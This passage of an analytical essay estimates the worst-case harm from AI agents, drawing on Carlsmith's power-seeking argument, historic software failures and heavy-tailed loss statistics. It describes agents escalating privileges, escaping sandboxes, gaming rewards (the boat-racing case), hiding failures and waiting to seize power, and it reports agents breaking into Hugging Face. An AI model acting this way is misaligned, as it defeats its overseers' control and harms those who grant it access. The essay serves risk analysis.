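The worst case is $10 million for both agents, but the expected loss per attempt rises from about $310,000 to $5.9 million. Less than doubling the chance of success at each step makes success on the whole path about nineteen times as likely. On a path of ten steps, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 35%. These per-step figures are invented, but researchers have measured agents' success on realistic attack paths in controlled tests.

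Persistence can partly make up for a lack of skill. If the weaker agent gets a second try at every step it fails, its chance of passing each step rises to 75%, and its chance of completing the path rises to 24%. Locking out an intruder after one failed attempt is therefore more useful against a weaker agent than it might seem.

A random bug would almost never complete a five-step path. If there are 1,000 possible actions at each step and only one is right, a program choosing at random would succeed about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. A million such programs, each making 1,000 attempts a day, would take about 2,700 years on average to succeed once. A planner can instead start from a goal and work backwards to the actions that would achieve it, which is one of Carlsmith's examples of planning.

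None of this helps an agent if one of the steps is impossible. If the courier's system has no connection to its other customers' accounts, the chance of success at that step is zero, and so is the chance of completing the path, however good the agent is at the other four steps. So the engineer only needs to make one step on every harmful path impossible, rather than make every step difficult.

Strictly speaking, capability affects only the frequency of the loss in this example, because the path to the $10 million loss existed before any agent could follow it. In practice, however, engineers calculate the worst case from the paths they can think of. Williams and Yampolskiy approximated it by imagining a human adversary with the agent's access. An agent that is better than people at finding such paths may do more harm than that adversary could, so their estimate is no longer an upper limit.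 In that case, the true maximum was always higher than people had estimated.

### Faults that nobody can locate

Some people object to calling an AI system software because its faults are so different. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code, change them, and write a test to catch the bug if it returns. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, so there may be no faulty line to find. No one can reliably trace the fault to a particular part of the training data either. FineWeb, a popular dataset, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Developers can retrain the model until it behaves well on every prompt they test, but an untested prompt may still bring out the fault, so they can't confirm that they have fixed it.

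The contrast is real, but people sometimes exaggerate it. Some ordinary bugs appear only with a rare combination of inputs, and tests can have bugs too. Engineers are also used to building safe systems from components that sometimes fail, for instance by running several in parallel or having a simpler program take over when the main one's output seems uncertain.

Neither difference has much bearing on how severe a failure is. If the pharmacy can't find out why its agent merged two patients with the same name, or can't be sure that retraining solved the problem, the agent may do it again, which affects how often the failure happens. But if controls outside the model limit the loss from one failure to $120,000, that limit holds whether or not anyone understands the model.

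A related difference between models and ordinary software does affect how severe the harm can be. Developers decide what ordinary software will do, but nobody fully specifies what a model will be able to do, and users sometimes discover abilities that its developers didn't know about. An engineer who doesn't know that her agent can find flaws in a sandbox will leave everything outside the sandbox off her list of what the agent could harm.

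### From a trillion dollars to permanent disempowerment

Carlsmith counts power-seeking as high-impact if it does more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the $770 billion he cites for Chernobyl. The threshold applies to the combined damage from all misaligned power-seeking systems, so it isn't an estimate of what a single agent could do.

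He reaches this point through a chain of conditional probabilities, all of them for the period up to 2070. He gives a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build the systems he is worried about, then 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, and 40% that it is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. If all that is true, he thinks there is a 65% chance of damage above $1 trillion, and if that happens, a 40% chance that it grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Multiplying the first four figures gives about 13.5% for the trillion-dollar failure, and including the fifth gives 5.4% for disempowerment. (A final 95%, for whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, gives his original overall estimate of about 5%.)

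By these numbers, people regain control in 60% of the cases in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith calls the figures unstable and subjective and has since raised his overall estimate, but he clearly doesn't think a very large failure must become permanent. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and the public might turn against the technology. He points out that several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans.

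He also gives reasons why correction might fail. Early incidents would alert people to the problem without solving it. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts to gain power will fail, so incidents may become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. A company that pays for extra safety may lose business to a reckless one. Climate change is his example of how long people can leave a problem unsolved after recognising it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

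### Objections

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that capability isn't power, and Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says an AI system that outperforms the best individual workers doesn't necessarily outperform the best human organisations with the best technology. But he expects people to give AI systems power. He imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines and help people win elections. Even if their keepers contained them at first, anyone who refused to use them would lose to someone who did, and the chimpanzees would gradually gain real influence. Carlsmith is predicting what people will do under competitive pressure. His prediction gives a pharmacy a reason to worry about how much access its agent will have in five years, but it isn't evidence that the agent can escape from a well-designed sandbox today.

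Another objection is that even a very intelligent agent has to wait for physical processes, such as the months it takes to run an experiment or build a factory. Carlsmith agrees that research and manufacturing can require laboratories, workers and a lot of time, and that large facilities are hard to hide. This limits how quickly some of the worst outcomes could happen, but it is much less reassuring about harm an agent can do with existing infrastructure, such as a power grid with automated controls. Delay also helps only if people use it. An agent with a long-term objective could behave well for years after deployment, until seizing power was worth the risk.

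Carlsmith expects defenders to have much better tools for detecting and stopping misbehaviour than people had in 2021, including other AI systems. If a defender's AI cut the more capable agent's chance of success at each step from 90% to 50%, the chance of completing the five-step path would fall back from 59% to 3%. That is a very good reason to invest in defence, but a low chance of success doesn't limit how bad the harm could be. The defence may be weaker than it looks if the defender's AI is a copy of the agent it is guarding against, or if the courier can't afford one.

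Finally, most AI failures do not involve seeking power. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers intended. In one case, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles instead of finishing the race, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. But Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems, and called the evidence for extreme forms of it "concerning but inconclusive".

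That summary was fair in 2023 but is now out of date, because agents have gained access that nobody meant them to have. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The objection is still a good point about frequency. If only one failure in a thousand involves power-seeking, an organisation may reasonably spend most of its effort on the other 999, but it can't use those 999 to estimate the worst case. The boat example also shows that the two kinds of failure are not clearly separate. An agent that searches for any way to raise its score will use whichever method works best, whether that is going round in circles or using somebody else's password.

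### What follows if the argument is sound

The pharmacy could not then find the most harm its agent might do by adding up the value of everything the agent's credentials open. Access would set no ceiling on the harm, at least for an agent that is capable enough and has a path out that nobody has closed. It does not follow that the harm would be infinite, or that terrible harm is certain or even likely. Bengio, who takes the danger of rogue AI very seriously, writes that the severity of the harm that might follow from misalignment "remains unknown". The harm from an agent with no path out would still have a ceiling, but its operator would have to show that there was no such path, and a list of the agent's permissions would not be enough.

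## What ordinary software failures have cost and what stopped them

The worst failures of ordinary software show how much harm a program can do with only the access people gave it. Such software doesn't try to escape or gain more access, and it can't detect people's attempts to stop it. These failures also test the claim that engineers can limit the harm from a bug with permissions, backups and patches.

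### Limits on paper and limits in hardware

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, at least two of them fatal.

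In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electrons. She made the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets, so one part of the program kept the old settings while another positioned the equipment for the new ones. Nothing checked that the two agreed. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed, so she told the machine to proceed, and it fired again. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same fault occurred with another patient at the clinic, who also died.

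An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same bug that killed people on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using the machine, because the students made unusual corrections at the keyboard. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25. Because the two machines shared the bug but not all of the protections, comparing them is close to a controlled experiment.

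In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, AECL put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion, but it left out programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL changed a switch and claimed that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that staff in Yakima, Washington, later believed a burned patient could not have had an overdose, partly because of this claim.

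In February 1987, twenty months after the first overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell clinics to stop routine treatment. The repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. According to Leveson and Turner, a Food and Drug Administration official later wrote that his agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. This is the engineer's argument about access, and it was sound here because the circuit limited the dose whatever the program did.

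Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, also had a limit that nothing enforced. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how the firm updated the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician failed to install the update on one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update gave a new purpose to the flag that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that detected when an order was complete.

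When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion of positions it didn't want. Knight lost over $460 million. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop an order. Staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits.

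Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the retired function, but nobody treated them as alerts. A year earlier, Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls met a rule requiring automatic limits, without considering whether the order program itself might malfunction. The people who tried to repair the program made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

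### Software that acts through people

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, an alarm program stalled at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The program alerted operators to changes on the power grid but could not itself cut off power. The operators heard no alarms and assumed that all was well. When the computer running the program failed, the system automatically moved the stalled program to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first computer and thought they had fixed it. Nobody told them until 15:42 that the alarms weren't working.

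On August 14, 2003, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each pushing more power onto the remaining lines. Soon after 16:00 the failures spread across eight American states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the U.S. cost alone.

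The software's share of the blame is open to argument. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from NERC, the power industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and specifically rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. FirstEnergy hadn't trimmed its trees, and its operators dismissed telephone calls from neighbouring utilities that should have alerted them. Still, the alarm program's failure took away the operators' usual means of noticing the problem while there was time to act.

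Automatic switches called relays, rather than control room operators, stopped the blackout from spreading further. Relays disconnect lines and generators when conditions threaten to damage them, and they split the grid within seconds, leaving most of the eastern United States outside the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the relays had worked as designed. But they were designed to protect equipment, and they did so partly by disconnecting power stations that customers needed.

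The Boeing 737 MAX had software with more direct control, but its safety also depended on what people would do. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. The program used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused it to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight more than twenty times. Each time the pilots corrected it, it could push again after five seconds. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157.

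MCAS did what Boeing had specified. Leveson and Turner had written decades earlier that most computer-related accidents come from errors in what engineers ask software to do, not in the code. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same aircraft by cutting power to the motor that MCAS controlled. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that should have replaced the motor. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed to the crash.

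Regulators ended the danger by grounding the fleet within days of the second crash. The US grounding lasted twenty months, while Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once per event. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

### One fault on millions of machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the core of Windows, where it has more power than almost any other program. On 19 July 2024 the company released an update that made the software check 21 values when it had only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that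 the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but computers that already had it kept crashing, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The fault stopped the computers from starting but didn't erase their data. CrowdStrike's software had enough access to erase it, so the harm was well below what was possible.

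NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, did erase data. It is the closest thing in ordinary software to an agent that extends its own access. Attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread to other computers by exploiting a flaw in Windows, and by collecting passwords from each infected computer's memory and using them to log in elsewhere. The stolen passwords worked even on computers whose owners had fixed the flaw. Using them was privilege escalation, much like the pharmacy's agent using the courier's password.

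The NotPetya malware spread out of Ukraine within hours through the internal networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It recovered the records that controlled access to its network only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one computer that held a copy. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, endorsed an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage. That is nearly twice the estimate for CrowdStrike's update, and NotPetya probably affected far fewer computers, although the two estimates cover different sets of victims.

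But NotPetya couldn't plan. Before encrypting a computer, it checked for a file with a particular name and stopped if it found one. Within a day, researchers had worked out that creating an empty file with that name would protect a computer. The program kept making the same check because no one had written instructions for it to do anything else. It also had no general method of searching the internet for new victims, so it mostly spread within networks it had already entered and others connected to them.

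### The false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. The United States launched fighters and put missile crews on alert, and officers took about six minutes to establish that the attack wasn't real. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip filled warning messages with false numbers of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The software had no adequate check that would have caught the hardware fault.

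The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing.

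These systems had very little access. They could put a message on a screen but could not launch a weapon. A list of their permissions would have made them look harmless, yet they could have contributed to a nuclear war. They could have done so without privilege escalation or intelligence, as long as people believed their messages. They are therefore the best evidence that the limit on the harm from an ordinary software fault can be too high to be of practical use.

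Accounts differ on how close the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 came to causing a war. American officials said that officers had compared the warnings with satellite and radar data and found no sign of an attack, which would mean the checks worked. But Robert Gates, who later led the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 220 missiles and then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when a third call said it was a false alarm. Historians disagree about which incident this was.

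The Russian government has said that the Soviet Union would never have considered using nuclear weapons on information from a single system, so Petrov's decision in 1983 mattered less than people think. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet command systems, thought leaders with only minutes to decide might well have retaliated if Petrov had reported the warning as real. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure that the warning was false.

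People had time to doubt the computers because the computers couldn't act. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a fictional system that can. It mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors without human approval. China's radar picks up the interceptors, and its commanders order a retaliatory strike. The error is much like the one in 1983, but no one is in a position, as Petrov was, to question the warning before the system fires.

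### What limited each failure

| Failure | What the software did | Fault | Recorded harm | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Set and fired a radiation beam | Missed a quick correction (Tyler) | Six overdoses, at least two fatal | Regulators' warnings, then a hardware cut-off |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Sent orders to stock exchanges | Old code on one server | Over $460 million | Staff stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
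| Blackout, 2003 | Warned grid operators | Alarm program stalled | 50 million people without power; $4–10 billion in the US | Automatic relays |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Moved the tail to lower the nose | Trusted one sensor | 346 deaths; over $18 billion for Boeing | Grounding, after pilots had stopped it once |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Ran inside the core of Windows | Read a value that wasn't there | 8.5 million computers; about $5.4 billion for large US firms | Withdrawal of the update, then manual repair |
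| NotPetya, 2017 | Copied itself and destroyed data | None (malicious by design) | About $10 billion | Gaps between networks, disconnection and some luck |
| Missile warnings, 1979–83 | Reported attacks to officers | Exercise data, a bad chip, reflected sunlight | Military alerts | Independent sensors and human judgement |

The size of the programming error had almost nothing to do with the size of the harm. A missing twenty-first value and a blown fuse in Chicago are both trivial faults, but the systems involved were connected to different equipment. This supports the view that severity depends on what the software is connected to, provided that people count as connections. Williams and Yampolskiy counted only direct control, but the alarm program in Ohio had no direct control over the grid. Similarly, an agent that only warned the pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations couldn't change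 a prescription, but patients could die if it stopped giving warnings and nobody noticed.

How tightly the connected parts depend on one another also matters. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because faults interact in ways that operators can't follow. The Ohio power lines were tightly coupled, since every line that failed added to the load on the rest. Perrow's theory mostly concerns whether such accidents will happen, but how much they destroy still depends on where something separates the parts.

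In some of these cases, but not all, systems with the same flaw failed together, which multiplied the harm. All eleven Therac-25s ran the same kind of software, and hundreds of 737 MAX aircraft had the same version of MCAS, but they didn't fail together because each failure also needed a local trigger, such as a fast typist or a broken sensor. That left time after the first failures to stop using the other machines and aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, an American regulator's analysis estimated that the 737 MAX fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the aircraft kept flying until the second crash.

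CrowdStrike's failure was different because the update itself triggered it, and the update reached every computer at almost the same time. If the company had sent it to 1% of those 8.5 million computers first and waited an hour, it might have disabled only 85,000. Identical copies of an agent would be dangerous in the same way if one input, such as a news report or a malicious web page, reached them all at once. Knight's failure complicates any simple rule about copies, because it began when one server differed from the other seven and got worse when the technicians made all eight alike.

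None of these faults adapted to the people fixing them. MCAS pushed back after each correction, but it was following one rule, and cutting the power to its motor stopped it. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist practised typing quickly until he could produce Malfunction 54 whenever he liked, which was possible only because the fault behaved the same way while he studied it. Even so, the repairs took a long time. AECL told the Yakima hospital that its machine couldn't have caused the burns, and told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses. Since people can need twenty months to deal with a fault that doesn't change, these cases are little reassurance about an agent that can hide its failures or look for another way in.

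Well-placed barriers can work even when nobody has predicted the particular fault, as the Therac-20's circuits and the grid's relays did. But an agent that could reprogram such a barrier would remove much of that protection. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### The disasters that nobody could describe

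This table and earlier histories include these cases because they were spectacular, so the cases don't show how much harm a typical failure does. Many smaller failures never become public. Leveson and Turner note that fear of lawsuits and lost business makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to find, unless a regulator or a legislature gets involved.

The record also can't include a failure that left no one to record it. If one of the missile warnings had started a full nuclear war, there might have been no inquiry and no one to add the case to a list. Only survivors can compile such a list, whether the danger was large or small. If each of the four false alarms had a 1% chance of leading to war, people would avoid war all four times in about 96% of cases. If the chance were 10% each, they would still avoid it in about 66% of cases. Their survival therefore slightly favors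 the smaller risk but can't rule out the larger one.

Among the failures with a cost estimate, the 737 MAX was the most expensive, at less than a fiftieth of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. This is some evidence that ordinary software failures rarely do more damage than that, but it can't show that worse failures are impossible, because the most destructive ones would be the least likely to leave survivors to record them.

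## What loss statistics say about the largest failures

A list of famous disasters leaves out the thousands of failures that each cost a few thousand dollars. Insurers and statisticians therefore collect records of as many losses as they can, large and small, and estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. If enormous losses were rare enough, the harm from failures like the pharmacy's would have a statistical limit, even if nobody had listed everything the agent could reach.

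### How a loss can have no average

Analysts usually estimate how many losses happen in a year separately from how large each one is. For the sizes, the simplest model with a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* exceeds some amount *x* is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge L$$

where *L* is the smallest loss the model covers and α measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. If *L* is $1 million and α is 2, one loss in a hundred exceeds $10 million. If α is 1, one in ten does, and if α is 0.5, almost one in three does.

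The average loss is

$$E[X] = L + \int_L^{\infty} \left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx$$

which equals α*L*/(α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the average is infinite. To see why, take α = 1 and sort the losses into bands. Ninety per cent of them fall between $1 million and $10 million, 9% between $10 million and $100 million, 0.9% between $100 million and $1 billion, and so on. Each band holds a tenth as many losses as the one before, but they are ten times as large, so every band adds the same $2.3 million to the average. There is no last band, so the total never stops growing. With α = 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one before it.

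*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with an old puzzle. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, though few people would pay more than $20 to play. Every actual prize is finite, and so is the average of any record of past games. But that average doesn't settle on a value as the record gets longer, because sooner or later somebody wins enough to outweigh much of what came before. Similarly, an infinite average in a model of losses means that the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones, not that any loss will be infinite.

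Such models are common in the study of catastrophes. Chen and Wang list published estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and for cyber losses. One study of banks' losses from operational failures estimated α at between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the estimates were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin.

### The record of cyber losses

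Advisen, a company that sells data to insurers, compiled 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, using news reports, regulators' records and data breach notices. More than 80% of the organisations affected were American. Advisen has a loss figure for only 4,667 of the events, about 3.5%. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) found in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* that 85% of these losses were below $2 million, while 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17%, about eight, exceeded $1 billion. The most expensive 0.5%, roughly 23 events, cost about as much as all the others combined.

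The study reports a mean loss of $16.8 million, about 160 times the median of $108,000. Both figures appear to come from a smooth curve that the researchers fitted to the losses. The averages in the study's table of categories imply that the recorded losses had a mean of about $10.8 million, roughly 100 times that median. Whichever mean is used, about 95% of losses were smaller.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, had already estimated α from the same source. They used 3,792 losses for which Advisen also had the company's revenue and number of employees. One of their methods, the Hill estimator, takes the *k* largest losses and measures how far they spread out above the next largest, which serves as a threshold:

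$$\hat{\alpha} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{x_i}{x_{\text{threshold}}}\right)^{-1}$$

The further the largest losses exceed the threshold, the lower the estimate of α. For most types of event, the Hill estimates of α were below 0.5, well within the range where the average is infinite.

In their other method, they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible version of the Pareto curve that statisticians use for losses above a threshold. They let α vary with the year and with the company's size, industry and country. The results were more mixed. For a hypothetical large company outside the United States, losses from disrupted networks had an infinite average, but those from the unauthorised disclosure of personal information had a finite one. Malavasi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite average.

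### Attacks and accidents in the same data

The types of event with very low Hill estimates include mistakes that organisations make when they configure, upgrade or operate their computer systems. These closely resemble ordinary software failures. Malavasi and colleagues had data on only 57 of these losses, with a median of $820,000 and a mean of $18.8 million.

Such accidents are a small part of the record. In the larger sample that Shevchenko and colleagues used, 107 of the 4,667 losses came from configuration errors (63) or errors in processing things like orders and payments (44). The processing errors are a mixture of software bugs, broken hardware, users' mistakes and weak security. Most of the other categories involve theft, fraud, extortion or intrusion, but the largest, with 1,916 losses, consists of organisations using personal information, without permission, to contact people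 or publicise facts about them.

The 107 errors cost about $42 million each on average, roughly four times the average for all events. But many cheap accidents are probably missing from the data, so this difference is weak evidence that accidents are worse than attacks. Laws often require a company to disclose a theft of personal data, but it can usually keep quiet about a failed upgrade unless the consequences are too large to hide.

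Malavasi and colleagues also tested whether different types of event need separate models. When they used dollar amounts, they couldn't distinguish one joint model from separate ones. Accidents and attacks might have similar tails, but there were so few accidents, and the losses were so erratic, that the test could easily have missed a difference. When they replaced the dollar amounts with ranks, which removes the influence of extreme losses, the separate models did differ from the joint one.

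### French police complaints point to a finite average

Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) reached a different result in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, which uses complaints of cybercrime to the Gendarmerie, the French force that polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities. Between July 2015 and April 2019 it registered 208,037 complaints, of which 60,985 stated a financial loss. The median loss was €522 and the largest about €8.1 million. They estimated α at 1.24, with a range of 1.21 to 1.26, using an algorithm that chooses the threshold for the tail automatically. An α above 1 means the average loss is finite, which they call a necessary condition for insuring the risk.

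But two of their other estimates are less reassuring. A standard maximum-likelihood fit to the largest losses gave an α of about 1.017, with a range that extends below 1, where the average loss is infinite. The Hill estimator gave 1.04, with a much wider range that also extends below 1. A further method gave 1.61. Small differences in α have large effects when α is close to 1. If losses above €10,000 followed an exact Pareto distribution, their average would be about €26,000 with an α of 1.61, €52,000 with 1.24, and €600,000 with 1.017.

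Small errors in the records also matter. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest complaints by hand and found that the most common mistake was a missing decimal point, which turned a loss of €500.00 into €50,000. Most of the sizable complaints concerned fraud and probably came from individuals. Someone who falls for a scam can lose only what they have or can borrow, so individuals' losses should have a thinner tail than companies' losses. The French data therefore suggest that some cyber losses have a finite average, but they are little help in estimating what a company could lose by giving an agent access to its main database.

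### Few events and rival curves

The tail by definition contains few events, and the standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses used to calculate it. Chen and Wang suggest using the largest 1% to 5% of a sample. The largest 5% of 4,667 losses is 233 events, which gives a standard error of about 7% of the estimate, but the largest 5% of 57 configuration errors is only three events, which raises it to 58%. Malavasi and colleagues avoided this shortage in their generalised Pareto fit by using all 57 errors, including one that cost about $1,200. It is debatable how much a loss that small can help in estimating the chance of a $1 billion loss.

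Other curves may also fit the same losses. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. It can produce enormous losses, but its average is always finite. Malavasi and colleagues fitted seven distributions to all their losses together. A statistical test rejected all seven, though the lognormal fitted best by a standard measure. For malicious data breaches alone, the lognormal passed the test and the generalised Pareto failed. For configuration and processing errors, the results were reversed.

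It is hard to tell these curves apart with the Hill estimator. The smooth curve in the 2022 study is a lognormal, with a finite average of $16.8 million. If real losses followed it exactly, the Hill estimator would, in a very large sample, give an α of about 0.4 from the largest half of the losses, 0.75 from the largest 5%, and 0.93 from the largest 1%. All three would wrongly suggest an infinite average. The estimate would rise above 1 only if the analyst used less than about 0.5% of the losses, or 23 events in a sample the size of Advisen's.

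The recorded losses show some signs of this thinning. About 5% of them exceed $10 million and 1.4% exceed $100 million, which corresponds to an α of 0.55 over that range. Between $100 million and $1 billion, α rises to 0.92. Only about eight losses exceed $1 billion, too few to show whether the tail keeps getting thinner.

The choice of curve matters most for losses larger than any in the record. Under the lognormal, about one loss in 130,000 exceeds $100 billion. Under a Pareto tail with α = 0.5, starting from the observed share of losses above $1 billion, about one in 6,000 does. Advisen's dataset contains no loss that large. In a sample of 4,667 losses, that absence would be almost certain if the lognormal were correct, but it would still occur about 45% of the time if the Pareto tail were correct.

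### Removing the ceiling and putting it back

Real losses do have an absolute ceiling, so a model with an infinite average can't be literally true of them. But Taleb and Cirillo show how it can still be useful. Let *Y* be a loss between a minimum *L* and a ceiling *H* far above anything yet observed. They transform each loss into

$$Z = L - H \log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

which has the same minimum but no maximum. Suppose *L* is $1 million and *H* is $10 billion. A loss of $100 million becomes $100.5 million, so the transformation hardly changes it. A loss of $5 billion becomes $6.9 billion, and one of $9.9 billion becomes $46 billion. As the original loss approaches the ceiling, the transformed one grows without limit.

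The transformed losses have no upper bound, so an analyst can fit a Pareto-type tail to them without contradiction, even one with an infinite average. The analyst then reverses the transformation and computes the average of the original, bounded losses. Taleb and Cirillo call this the shadow mean because it isn't immediately visible in the data. Unlike the average of the recorded losses, it accounts for losses that are possible but haven't happened yet.

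*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people, using the world's population of 7.7 billion as the ceiling. For the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the recorded average is 13.9 million deaths, but the shadow mean is 20.1 million. The recorded average therefore understates the danger by almost a third.

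The estimate of α behind the shadow mean is about 0.6, but it is very uncertain because there are so few epidemics in the data. The range within two standard errors is about 0.4 to 1.7, and values above 1 would give a finite average even without a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data, changing each death toll at random by up to 20%, and the copies consistently implied an infinite average. This suggests that errors of that size in the historical records wouldn't change the result, but it doesn't make up for the small number of large epidemics.

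The epidemic calculation can also take *H* from census figures, since a disease can't kill more people than there are. There is no comparable figure for a failure of software or an agent.

### The ceiling decides the average

Suppose that the losses from some kind of failure follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million, cut off at a ceiling *H*. Rescaling the distribution so that all losses fall between *L* and *H* gives an average of

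$$E[X] = \frac{\sqrt{L}\,(\sqrt{H} - \sqrt{L})}{1 - \sqrt{L/H}} = \sqrt{L \times H}.$$

A ceiling of $10 billion gives an average loss of $100 million. A ceiling of $10 trillion gives $3.2 billion, about 32 times as much, although the typical loss hardly changes:

| Assumed ceiling | Median loss | Average loss | Chance that 100 losses include none above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.9 million | $100 million | 100% |
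| $1 trillion | $4.0 million | $1 billion | 40% |
| $10 trillion | $4.0 million | $3.2 billion | 38% |

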